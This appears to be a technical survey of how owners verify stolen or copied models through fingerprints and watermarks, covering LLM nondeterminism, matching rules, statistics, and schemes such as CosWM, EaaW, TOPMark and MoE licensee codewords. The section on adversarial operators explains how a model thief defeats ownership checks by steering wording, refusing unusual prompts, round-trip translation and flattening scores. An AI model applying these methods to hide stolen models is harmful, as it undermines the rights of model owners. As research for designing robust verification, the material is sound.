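In an exact-match check, the owner sends a secret prompt to a suspected copy, and the check passes only if the reply matches the owner's stored answer exactly. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most fingerprints for language models behind an API work this way. A single changed word can make such a check fail, and some changes are unintentional.

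### Why a perfect copy can give a different answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer rounds each result to three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 and 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

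A language model adds up a great many numbers for every token, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of addition varies. Servers process several clients' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. An identical batch would give the same result, but a client can't control how busy the server is.

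The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and received 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times, so if an owner had stored it as the reference, an exact-match check would have rejected an identical copy of the model 92% of the time. Storing only the first 100 tokens would have prevented these failures.

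When the lab rewrote the model's operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten operations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, have adopted the same approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

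This only helps a verifier if the operator uses the same software and hardware as the owner. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and version of the chips also change a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can grow into a different chain of thought. A single shared system would solve this, but *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes that as unrealistic for commercial services.

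Checks that compare scores have the same problem. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models 50 times in changing batches and recorded the ten highest token probabilities at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was similar across models and chips but grew with batch size.

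The low typical figure is a little misleading, because most of the ten probabilities were close to zero and could change only slightly. A small change in a logit changes its softmax probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.029 at p = 0.97. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found substantial variation in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and almost none near 0 or 1. A check that compares mid-range probabilities therefore needs a tolerance even when nobody has altered the scores.

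### Tolerating small differences

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of how a customer can confirm that a provider is running the promised model correctly. It measures a distance instead of requiring an exact match. The provider and the customer use the same random seed, so they add the same random numbers to the logits before choosing the token with the highest total. If the customer's own copy of the model chooses a different token from the provider, the distance is the gap between the two tokens' totals; otherwise it is zero. The customer averages this distance over many tokens and compares the average with the range found on trusted machines.

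More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. If the mismatches were evenly spread, a freely written answer of 10 tokens would match in full about 82% of the time, and one of 100 tokens only 13%. In practice, the mismatches cluster. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that answers to thousands of fixed-seed queries to OpenAI's API diverged at only a few positions. An owner can therefore improve the odds of an exact match by storing short answers and testing them on several machines first.

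Quantization causes larger differences. Karvonen and colleagues could almost always tell a model with 4-bit parameters from the original within 300 tokens. Their test would reject the quantized model because the provider promised a different one, but an ownership check has to accept it as a copy. The two tests therefore need different thresholds, even if they use the same distance. An ownership verifier also can't count on the operator to share a random seed.

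Sampling adds more variation. If each token of a five-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer appears 59% of the time, compared with 95% if each token has a probability of 0.99. Training a fingerprint until its answer is nearly certain therefore protects it from both sampling and numerical noise, but also makes the answer stand out to an operator who can see the model's probabilities.

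### When the operator tries to prevent the match

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests ten fingerprinting schemes against such an operator. In the paper's threat model, the operator has the fingerprinted model's parameters and knows how the scheme works, but does not know the secret prompts and answers. The operator also has no other model of the same quality, since otherwise they would have no reason to steal this one. The operator wants to keep serving useful answers while making the owner's check fail.

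Usefulness was measured as average accuracy on four benchmarks, relative to the same model without interference. The benchmarks cover instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and short factual questions. The short questions are important because a method that disturbs the first few words of an answer does the most damage when the answer is only a few words long.

The owner can choose how strictly to compare the texts. Suppose the stored answer is "violet harbour" and its keyword is "harbour":

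| Answer from the suspected copy | Prefix match | Substring match | Keyword match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violet harbour | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The phrase is violet harbour | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| It describes a harbour at dusk | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A prefix match requires the answer to begin with the stored text, a substring match accepts the text anywhere in the answer, and a keyword match requires only the essential word.

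The simplest way for an operator to interfere is to steer the model away from its most likely wording at the start of each answer. This defeated 80% of prefix matches but only 38% of keyword matches against Instructional Fingerprinting, an early scheme that trains a model to give fixed replies to odd prompts, because the model often produced the secret word later in its answer. Looser matching therefore forces the operator to interfere with more of the text to suppress the word, which makes the service worse for ordinary clients.

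The operator can preserve more of the model's usefulness by interfering only where the model assigns suspiciously high probability to its next words, as it tends to when reproducing a memorised answer. Most ordinary answers then change little. This method defeated every keyword match for Instructional Fingerprinting while losing less than 5% of the model's usefulness. Training the fingerprint less thoroughly would make it harder to spot, but Nasery and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning erases weaker fingerprints more easily.

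The table compares their headline results with the results under the most lenient check they report for each scheme. Evasion is the share of secret prompts for which the check failed.

| Scheme | Headline evasion | Most lenient check | Evasion under that check | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | Keyword | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | Substring | 95% | Under 6% |
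| Perinucleus | 100% | Substring | 100% | Under 5% |
| ImF | 100% | Wording overlap above 90% | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | 100% | Substring | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | Keyword, in any of four rewordings | About 95% on Qwen, 70% on Llama | Almost none |
| ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | 100% | Operator refuses the prompt | 100% | Almost none |
| Domain-specific watermark | 65% | Statistical test | 65% | 8% |

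The paper's abstract describes the evasion as complete for all ten schemes, but its results support that for eight, and for only six under the more lenient checks. ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint failed for a different reason from the others. Their owners find the secret prompts by automated search, which produces text so unnatural that an operator can recognise the prompts and refuse them, leaving no answer for any matching rule to check.

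EditMF and FPEdit did better because their answers are less conspicuous. Both insert facts by directly editing a small part of the model, which then assigns lower probability to the answers than it would after ordinary fingerprint training. EditMF also did better because it asks the same question in four ways and accepts any correct answer. When it used only one wording, the operator evaded it every time.

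Nasery and colleagues rule out rewriting every answer with a second model, arguing that the second model would have to be as good as the first. This assumption may be too favourable to the owner, because rewording a sentence is usually easier than working out what it should say. Sun and colleagues tested a less demanding version, translating each answer into another language and back, and it defeated Instructional Fingerprinting on all three models they tried.

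### Requiring some answers instead of all

A verifier with several secret prompts does not need every answer to match. If each of n answers from a true copy survives with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least m survive is

P(matches ≥ m) = Σₖ₌ₘⁿ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The same formula gives the false-positive rate if p is the chance that an unrelated model matches one answer. The table uses ten prompts, a survival rate of 0.5 and a 1% chance of a false match per answer.

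| Matches required | True copy passes | Unrelated model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 10 | 98.9% | 0.43% |
| 3 of 10 | 94.5% | 0.011% |
| 5 of 10 | 62.3% | 0.0000024% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | Practically never |

If the check required all ten answers to match, it would miss 999 out of 1,000 copies. With a threshold of three matches, it finds almost all copies and wrongly flags about one unrelated model in 9,000.

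Looser matching can help copies pass, but it also flags more unrelated models. If accepting a keyword raised the chance of an accidental match from 1% to 5%, requiring three matches out of ten would flag 1.15% of unrelated models, a hundred times as many as before. To bring that rate back to about 0.01%, the verifier would have to require five matches. A copy whose answers still survived only half the time would then pass 62% of the time, so the looser rule is worthwhile only if it raises the survival rate to about 70% or more.

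Existing schemes use rules of this kind. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) introduced Chain & Hash, which trains a model to answer unusual questions with randomly chosen words. The version that Sun and colleagues tested has ten questions, draws the answers from a list of 256 and requires two matches. If an unrelated model matched each answer with a probability of 1 in 256, it would pass about 0.07% of the time.

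The evasion rates count individual prompts, so they also mean something different when a verifier combines answers. Chain & Hash used 128 prompts in the test where 95% of substring matches failed, so about six answers still matched. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching on each answer, a verifier who required six matches out of 128 would wrongly flag 0.2% of unrelated models and still recognise the copy about 62% of the time. This assumes that the answers survive independently, which may be optimistic. With ten prompts and two matches required, the verifier would recognise the same copy only 9% of the time.

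A larger set of prompts therefore helps against partial but not complete evasion. But some of the 100% evasion results come from sets of just 16 prompts. Even with a true survival rate of 17%, 5% of such tests would produce no matches. An owner with hundreds of prompts might do better than those results suggest.

### Fingerprints that do not depend on wording

Nasery and colleagues recommend natural prompts, answers that do not stand out in the model's probabilities, checks that do not require exact recitation, and fingerprints that reveal nothing about each other. Newer schemes use some of these recommendations.

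*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* removes the problem of wording by using multiple-choice questions. For each question, the owner picks an answer the original model is normally unlikely to give, then searches for extra text that makes the model choose it. The verifier counts how often the suspected copy makes the same choice, treating unclear answers as failures. Across four model families, the average AUC was 0.986, compared with 0.888 for ProFLingo, 0.793 for TRAP and 0.913 for ZeroPrint.

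Chance matches are more common with only four options. If an unrelated model picked the target 25% of the time, a verifier with ten questions would need eight matches to keep false positives below 0.1%, and a copy with a survival rate of 0.5 would pass only 5% of the time. With 100 questions, 40 matches would be enough, and the same copy would pass 98% of the time. A more serious weakness is that the owner finds the extra text with the same search technique that produces the unnatural prompts of ProFLingo and RoFL. The paper assumes the operator will answer its prompts, but a filter for strange text would probably catch many of them.

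PROSE, the scheme of Sun and colleagues, uses ordinary questions instead. The owner chooses a subject, such as school mathematics, and a private set of sentence structures. Each structure specifies how the parts of a statement relate, such as a calculation and its result, but leaves the wording open. The owner trains the model to express its conclusions in these structures when answering questions on that subject. To check a suspected copy, the verifier asks it 100 new questions, and a second model judges whether each conclusion has one of the private structures.

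Sun and colleagues estimate that unmarked models use the same structures by chance at most 2.95% of the time. To keep false positives below 0.1%, they require more than 22 detections out of 100. This threshold comes from a general bound and is very cautious, since an exact binomial calculation would require only 10. The marked models produced 94 to 100 detections under normal conditions.

PROSE was compared with five earlier schemes on three small language models. The table shows how many models each check succeeded on after three kinds of change.

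| Scheme | Parameters stored in 4 bits | Prompt reworded | Answer translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Perinucleus | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Chain & Hash | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| CTCC | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Semantically conditioned watermark | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| PROSE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

CTCC hides its signal in the relation between several turns of a conversation. It failed on two of the three models after pruning removed half their parameters, whereas PROSE passed all 57 of its tests. PROSE also survived distillation, while the other five schemes failed every distillation test. When a new model was trained on 1,000 of the marked model's answers, only 50 of them about mathematics, the verifier detected PROSE's structures in 57 of 100 conclusions.

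However, these operators did not know what to look for. Sun and colleagues leave open what would happen if an operator learned some of the structures and rewrote conclusions to avoid them. Any fingerprint that repeats one pattern in many answers carries this risk, because the operator can study the pattern by questioning the model. Secret answers with nothing in common are harder to discover this way, but the model's owner has to make it memorise each one.

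The watermark in the last row of Nasery and colleagues' results shows the other side of that trade-off. After each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary anew into "green" and "red" words, and the owner trains the model to favour green ones when it discusses a chosen subject, such as health. Nasery and colleagues learned part of the division by comparing the marked model's probabilities with those of another model. When they suppressed the green words they had identified, the median p-value per answer (the probability that unmarked text would look at least as green) rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05, and 65% of the answers no longer showed the watermark at their threshold of 0.01.

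But a verifier can combine the answers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), a later version of this scheme, joins the answers to several prompts and tests them as one text. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a count of green words 1.64 standard deviations above normal. For ten such answers combined, the count would be 1.64 × √10 = 5.2 standard deviations above normal, which would happen by chance about once in ten million tries. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that more queries would strengthen the check, but warn that the operator might recognise the subject and block it.

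### A wave across many scores

The same principle works for numerical scores. *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu and colleagues, 2022) presents CosWM, a watermark designed to survive when a thief trains a copy on the averaged answers of several models. CosWM makes one class's score rise and fall in a regular wave as the input changes along a secret direction.

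The owner's key consists of a target class, a frequency f and a random direction v. Multiplying each input value by the matching entry of v and adding up the results gives a single number for every image, its position t. The model then reports the following score for the target class, where q is the normal score and ε sets the strength of the watermark:

q′ = [q + ε(1 + cos(f·t))] / (1 + 2ε)

The other classes share a wave that moves in the opposite direction, so the scores still sum to 1. If "car" is the target class and ε is 0.05, its normal score of 0.97 becomes a value from 0.882 to 0.973, depending on the image's position. The owner also uses the altered scores during training, which limits the loss of accuracy. A copy trained on the model's answers also learns the wave.

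To find it, the verifier does the following:

1. Send the suspected copy a set of images, preferably ones from its training data, and keep those with a high enough score for the target class.
2. Calculate each image's position from the secret direction.
3. Fit waves of many frequencies to the scores. A standard method for unevenly spaced data, the Lomb-Scargle periodogram, measures how well each one fits.
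4. Divide the average strength near the secret frequency by the average strength elsewhere. A high ratio indicates a copy.

In one experiment, the copy showed a clear peak at the secret frequency, which disappeared with a different random direction. This suggests that the verifier can estimate the false positive rate without sending more queries, by repeating the calculation with thousands of other random directions and counting how often the ratio is as high as with the real key.

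Charette and colleagues needed about 100 images to detect the wave in a copy of one model and 1,000 for a copy of eight models averaged together. If only one of the eight carries the watermark, averaging makes its wave eight times smaller. DAWN, an earlier watermark, relies on wrong labels for selected queries. CosWM identified copies about as well as DAWN when the thief used one or two models, and clearly better when the thief used four or eight. The experiments used small image classifiers, and a stronger wave reduced accuracy.

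Rounding and random noise make the wave harder to see, but the verifier can compensate by using more images. If the scores vary around the wave with standard deviation σ, the typical error in the wave's measured height is about σ√(2/n) for n images. In the example, the wave rises and falls by 0.045 around its average. The table assumes that scores already vary by 0.05 from image to image and that rounding errors behave like random noise.

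| What the operator reports | Total variation | Error with 100 images | Error with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Two decimals | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| One decimal | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Random shifts of up to 0.48 | 0.149 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

Even under the heavy noise in the last row, which preserves only the top label, the CosWM wave is almost seven times as large as the error with 1,000 images. By the earlier calculation, a GradSigns verifier would need at least 23,000 queries to average out the same noise. This is because a small step changes the score only slightly, while the CosWM wave is a large change in the score itself.

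A fixed rule for altering scores can do more damage than noise. A higher softmax temperature changes the wave's shape but not its frequency, so the peak should remain. In a two-class model, the reverse sigmoid with the settings used earlier would squeeze scores between 0.882 and 0.973 into the range from 0.720 to 0.731, about an eighth of the original swing. Reporting every score above 0.88 as 1, or reporting only labels, would remove the wave completely.

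CosWM's verifier reads only the target class's score and keeps only images for which that score is high, so an API that reports the top label and its score would usually be enough. Hu and colleagues' TOPMark also relies on averaging, but it does so within each answer, by combining several of the top-k scores.

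## Watermarks that can be read from labels or a few scores

GradSigns needs precise scores because each of its queries changes one pixel slightly. A watermark that responds to larger changes in the image can work with coarser outputs. *Explanation as a Watermark* (EaaW; Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides a string of bits in how a model's confidence changes when the verifier blacks out whole patches of an image. The verifier normally uses one score per query. It can also read the bits from labels alone, but this takes many more queries.

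### Blacking out patches

The owner picks a trigger image, which keeps its correct label, and divides it into k patches, one for each bit. To read the bits, the verifier does the following:

1. Make copies of the image with different patches blacked out. For each copy, a mask lists every patch as 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden).
2. Send the copies to the suspected model and record the score for the correct class each time.
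3. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the mask. The weight of a patch estimates how much the score rises when that patch is visible.
4. Read a negative weight as 0 and any other weight as 1.

Step 3 uses ridge regression. If M is the table of masks and v is the list of scores, the weights are

w = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹Mᵀv

The constant λ penalises large weights, which keeps the estimates stable from one set of masks to another. To embed the watermark, the owner fine-tunes the model with an extra loss term that pushes every weight to the correct side of zero by at least 0.01.

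In the standard version, the verifier sends k copies, each with a single patch hidden. If λ is small enough to ignore, the formula simplifies to

wᵢ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)/(k − 1) − vᵢ

Each bit therefore depends on whether hiding its patch gives a score below or above a common threshold, which is slightly higher than the average score. With 256 patches and an average score of 0.940, the threshold is 0.944. If hiding one patch gives a score of 0.92, its weight is 0.024 and its bit is 1. If hiding another gives 0.96, its weight is −0.016 and its bit is 0.

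This takes one query per bit, so a 64-bit watermark on CIFAR-10 needs 64 queries, compared with 19,250 for GradSigns. In their main image tests, which used a small network and up to 1,024 bits, Shao and colleagues read at least 98.9% of the bits correctly. Watermarks of 64 or 256 bits lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, and 1,024 bits lowered it by up to 3.5. With longer watermarks, they could still read 96% of the bits at a length of 3,025, but only 60% at 3,600.

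They did not test rounded scores, but the effect can be estimated from the margin of 0.01. Rounding to two decimals moves each score by at most 0.005, and the threshold by at most about the same amount, so a weight with the full margin would almost never change sign. Rounding to one decimal can move a score by 0.05, which would destroy most of the bits unless the scores lay on both sides of a rounding point. Random noise matters less than for GradSigns. The noise in the GradSigns perturbation test had a standard deviation of about 0.0016, a sixth of the margin. With a standard deviation of 0.01, up to 16% of the bits would be wrong, and averaging four answers per copy would reduce this to about 2%.

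The watermark also withstood changes to the model. More than 85% of the bits were still correct after 20 epochs of further training, and more than 90% were correct after pruning. An operator can also black out random parts of every image sent as a query. Hiding 1% of each image instead of 0.1% cut the model's accuracy from 74% to about 65%, and the verifier could still read at least 91% of the bits. The tests did not include distillation.

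EaaW also works on language models, with hidden words instead of hidden patches. In GPT-2, an early language model, all 128 bits of the longest watermark were readable. But the verifier needs the probability the model gives to each word of a text chosen in advance, and an API that reports only the most likely words may leave out some of these probabilities.

### Reading the bits from labels

If the API returns only labels, the verifier records a 1 when the model classifies a masked image correctly and a 0 otherwise. Hiding one patch rarely changes the label, so the verifier has to hide many patches at once, in random combinations. Each answer then contains at most one bit of information about all the patches together, so the verifier needs more answers.

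Shao and colleagues tested this with a 256-bit watermark and photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the results when the owner trained with as many masked images as the verifier used in the check.

| Masked images | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|
| 256 | 56.6% |
| 512 | 67.6% |
| 1,024 | 73.4% |
| 2,048 | 89.5% |
| 4,096 | 94.5% |

Before releasing the model, the owner has to plan for how many queries the verifier will use. When the owner trained with 256 masks, a verifier using 4,096 queries could read only 63.3% of the bits. When the owner trained with 4,096 masks, a verifier using 256 queries could read 48.8%, no better than guessing.

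The paper concludes that an adversary "cannot remove the watermark without changing the predicted classes". For output perturbation, this is correct in the narrow sense that altering the scores without changing any labels does not affect the 94.5% reading. An owner who prepared for label-only reading therefore has a fallback against rounding, noise and rules such as the reverse sigmoid.

The claim is weaker than it sounds, however, because the watermark depends only on the labels of the masked trigger images. Ordinary clients rarely send photographs full of black squares, so an operator who detects such images could answer them with random labels and hardly affect anyone else. The images would not be difficult to detect, since the check consists of 4,096 versions of the same picture. Further training could also change the labels of masked images while leaving those of normal images intact.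 Shao and colleagues tested further training only with the score-based reading.

### When the watermark is a picture

The watermark in most of these tests was a small black-and-white picture of the letters "AI". A recognisable logo is better than random bits in one respect, because nobody can query someone else's model, write down the bits and pass them off as a logo. But with a logo, it is wrong to expect an unrelated model to match half the bits.

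If a share a of the logo's bits are 1, and the verifier reads a share b as 1 from an unrelated model, the expected share of matches is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This equals one half only if a or b equals one half. Suppose 80% of the logo's bits are 1. If the verifier reads 40% of the bits as 1, the expected match is 44%. If the API returns the same score for every masked image, the standard formula gives every patch a positive weight, so every bit reads as 1 and the match is 80%. With 256 bits, this would be overwhelming evidence of copying under a test that assumes each bit matches with probability one half, even though the scores contain no information.

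In one published test with 1,024 bits, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model matched 43.0% of the logo. Fair coin tosses would land that far from one half only about once in 130,000 tries, but the verification test gave a p-value of 0.714, which is no sign of a relationship. That test, Pearson's chi-squared, checks whether the ones in the reading coincide with the ones in the logo more or less often than their numbers alone would produce, so it handles an unbalanced logo correctly. A near-complete mismatch also passes, which helps if the operator reverses the order of the scores.

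The threshold for passing is a bigger problem. Shao and colleagues calculate a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of forging a claim, but that is the chance that random bits match perfectly. Their check passes whenever the p-value is below 0.01, which an unrelated image would reach about one time in 100, so a cheat could try 100 trigger images and expect about one to pass. An intact 64-bit watermark gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, so the owner could still pass with a much stricter threshold.

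An owner can also combine the logo with a random key, a secret sequence that determines which of the logo's bits are flipped. If the owner commits to the sequence in advance, an unrelated model matches each bit with probability one half, and the verifier can still recover a recognisable picture. A random watermark was as easy to embed as the logo, so flipping bits should not make embedding harder.

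### How much a label can carry

Using 16 queries for each bit, as the label-only version of EaaW does, may seem wasteful. Hu and colleagues argue that any watermark in labels faces a basic limit, because the model needs the same labels for its real task. They state the limit in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(label; watermark | true class) ≤ log C − I(label; true class)

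A label from a model with C classes can carry at most log₂ C bits, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes. If a ten-class model is always right and the classes are equally common, the true class accounts for all 3.32 bits and nothing is left for the watermark. If the model is right 94.6% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, at most 0.47 bits are left for the watermark.

They tested the argument by training a CIFAR-10 model on 250 rotated images from one class, which served as triggers. When all the triggers had the same wrong label, the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 11.3 points, about as much as if it had stopped recognising the class. When each trigger had its own random label, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, but the watermark was fragile. The model at first gave 92% of the triggers their assigned labels, but this dropped to 16% after further training and to 13% after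 distillation. An unmarked model gave the assigned label 9% of the time.

The experiment supports the conclusion better than the formula does. The formula limits the information in one label, but a verifier can send hundreds of triggers, and a few tenths of a bit from each would be more than enough for a yes-or-no decision. The formula also applies only to images that the model has to classify correctly. EaaW avoids the conflict because it uses photographs with half their patches missing, which don't need correct labels. Ordinary triggers are harder to use because a network may treat similar images alike, so wrong labels on rotated cars can spread to normal cars.

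### Splitting the scores into two groups

Hu and colleagues' own watermark, TOPMark, leaves the label alone and uses the scores below it. The owner rotates some training images to make triggers and gives each a secret bit. For text models, the owner replaces words with synonyms instead. The verifier reads the bit in three steps:

1. Set aside the scores that express the model's actual prediction. In the main experiments these were the top three.
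2. Divide the other classes into two groups using a hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and a secret key.
3. Average the scores in each group. The bit depends on which average is higher.

During training, an extra loss term pushes the averages for each trigger in the direction the watermark requires. The reading procedure has no adjustable parameters, so nobody can tune it to find a watermark in someone else's model. The procedure also works with different numbers of scores, since a group of any size has an average.

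On six datasets of images, texts and purchase records, the watermark lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Hu and colleagues tried to remove it by further training, two kinds of pruning, and distillation, each with 20% of the original training data. With a threshold that flagged 5% of unmarked models, they detected 99.5% of the altered image classifiers on average. The best competing method detected 88.6% and needed access to the model's parameters, while the trigger sets of Adi and colleagues detected 64.5%. When a thief trained a CIFAR-100 copy on labels alone, detection fell to 55%, although the copy's accuracy was also 23 points below the original's.

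Each figure comes from 20 marked and 20 unmarked models. A perfect result in 20 trials is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%, and testing 20 unmarked models cannot establish a false-positive rate much below 5%. An owner who wants stronger evidence can draw the secret bits at random. An unrelated model then has a one-half chance of matching each bit, so requiring at least 66 matches on 100 triggers keeps the false-positive rate below 0.1%.

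### Whether three scores are enough

Averaging also protects the bit from noise. Suppose the operator adds independent noise with variance σ² to every logit, and the two groups contain n₀ and n₁ logits. By the same rules as for GradSigns, the difference between the two averages has a noise variance of

σ²/n₀ + σ²/n₁ = σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

An API that reports log probabilities gives the same difference as one that reports logits. Each log probability is the logit minus a constant shared by all classes, and the constant cancels in the subtraction.

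The table shows what this means for single triggers, assuming that the watermark separates the two averages by 1 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 or 3.

| Scores in the two groups | Noise variance of the difference | Bits read correctly, σ = 1 | Bits read correctly, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0.04σ² | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 5 and 5 | 0.4σ² | 94% | 70% |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5σ² | 79% | 61% |
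| 1 and 1 | 2σ² | 76% | 59% |

This is relevant to the paper's practical finding that three scores are enough for strong verification. Hu and colleagues reached it by varying the number of reported scores on models that had undergone further training or distillation, which change the model but do not add noise to its answers. With three scores, at best one group has two members and the other has one, so there is almost no averaging. If the key assigned classes at random, all three scores would fall into the same group about a quarter of the time, and the verifier would have nothing to compare. Training can reduce this problem by moving suitable classes into the top three.

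The verifier can make up for the noise by using more triggers, but only if the owner has trained a large number of them into the model. With σ = 3 and three usable scores, a copy would reach the threshold of 66 matches out of 100 only about 16% of the time. With 1,000 triggers, the threshold is 550 matches, and the copy would almost always pass. In heavy noise, three scores require about 37 times as many triggers as two groups of 50 scores, provided the watermark separates the averages equally well in both cases.

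Hu and colleagues tested noisy outputs by adding Gaussian noise to all the logits, to all but the highest, and to all but the top three or five. The noise never substantially weakened the watermark without first severely damaging the model's usefulness. The watermark resisted noise better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, as the formula predicts for larger groups.

Their calculation assumes that the noise is independent for each logit and that the operator doesn't know the key. The second assumption matters more. For a random split, the average variance over all possible keys is (σ² − c)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where c is the average covariance between the errors of two classes. Correlated errors therefore do little harm as long as the operator cannot match them to the groups. An operator who knew the key could add one random number to every logit in the first group and another to every logit in the second,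 which would make the variance 2σ² however large the groups were.

An operator without the key can still defeat TOPMark by removing information instead of adding noise. In the car example, the operator could report the true 0.97 for "car" and divide the remaining 0.03 equally among the other nine classes. Any two groups of those classes would then have the same average. Rounding can have a similar effect in models with many classes. If the top score is 0.97 in a 100-class model, the other 99 scores average 0.0003, so most of them round to zero even at three decimals. Large groups help against noise, but they are made up of the small scores that rounding erases first. An owner who expects an API to return only a few scores should not set the top three aside.

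### Stolen parts of a model

A thief may also keep only part of a model. Many image systems begin with an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of features, and the thief can attach a new classifier to a stolen encoder. The new classes may be unrelated to the old ones, so the owner can't test for a particular label. According to Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ArmSSL*, checks that only look for changed labels can also fail when the new classifier's training images are very different from the verifier's.

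In ArmSSL, the owner trains the encoder so that adding a small trigger pattern to an image produces features unrelated to those of the original. A classifier built on the encoder, whatever classes it predicts, is then usually less confident when the trigger is present. The verifier tests whether confidence falls by more than 0.15 on average, or 0.2 for encoders trained on larger photographs.

With 20 pairs, the p-values for four new tasks were between 10⁻⁷ and 0.018, all below the limit of 0.05. Jiang and colleagues recommend 200 pairs, which brought every p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. None of the 64 unmarked encoders they tested produced a false match. They did not test altered scores, but rounding to two decimals changes the difference between two scores by at most 0.01, which is small compared with a margin of 0.15. The trade-off for this tolerance is that the owner gets only a yes-or-no answer.

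### Text or log probabilities from a language model

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) compares the two kinds of access directly. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The watermark identifies which licensee leaked a copy. Each licensee gets a 32-bit codeword made of 16 positions, each with four possible values.

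The owner trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each value at each position, and adds 16 of them to each licensee's copy. Each position also has a secret trigger, which is either a string of rare symbols or an invented word. When a prompt begins with the trigger, the weight changes steer the router toward a particular expert, which slightly changes the next-token probabilities.

To read the codeword through an API, the owner builds versions of the model with different codewords and calculates the probability each version assigns to the suspect model's answers. Because there are over four billion possible codewords, the owner first chooses the best value for each position separately. The owner then revisits one position at a time, keeping the others fixed, until no value changes.

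With text access, the verifier sends eight prompts for each position, 128 in all, and receives up to 32 tokens per answer. With log-probability access, the verifier sends 256 prompts and receives all the log probabilities for the first token of each answer. Liu and colleagues tested 16 copies of each of five models with three kinds of prompt. They recovered the complete codeword in 234 of 240 tests from text and in 239 of 240 from log probabilities. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight.

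Text works so well because small differences accumulate over many tokens. Suppose the correct version of the model gives each token a probability 5% higher, on average, than a wrong version does. A 32-token answer is then 1.05³² ≈ 4.8 times as probable under the correct version, and eight such answers together are about 266,000 times as probable.

The scores in this calculation come from the owner's models, so an operator who returns only text cannot distort them by rounding. Even the log-probability method should tolerate some rounding. It uses the suspect's probabilities only as weights for the owner's own log probabilities:

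score of a version = Σ p_suspect(token) · ln p_version(token)

If the API rounds a probability of 0.0004 to zero, the sum loses a tiny term. An API that reports only 20 tokens would leave out more terms, but usually ones with little weight. Liu and colleagues tested neither case, and their figure of 239 depends on a complete list, which few commercial services provide.

Liu and colleagues could still read over 97% of the positions through the API after adding moderate noise to the router, and all of them after further training. Removing half of the experts in the watermarked layers lowered the figure to 71% in the worst case. The text test always used the most likely token, so random sampling would probably require more prompts. An operator could also filter out prompts that begin with strange symbols. Liu and colleagues checked for false positives on the unmarked originals of the five models,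 and none appeared to carry a codeword. They did not report API tests on models from other developers.

### Scoring the suspect's text at home

Yang and colleagues use the same idea to recognise models that carry no watermark. Their fingerprint, TOPF, compares token probabilities but needs only text from the suspect's API. The verifier computes every probability with models on their own hardware.

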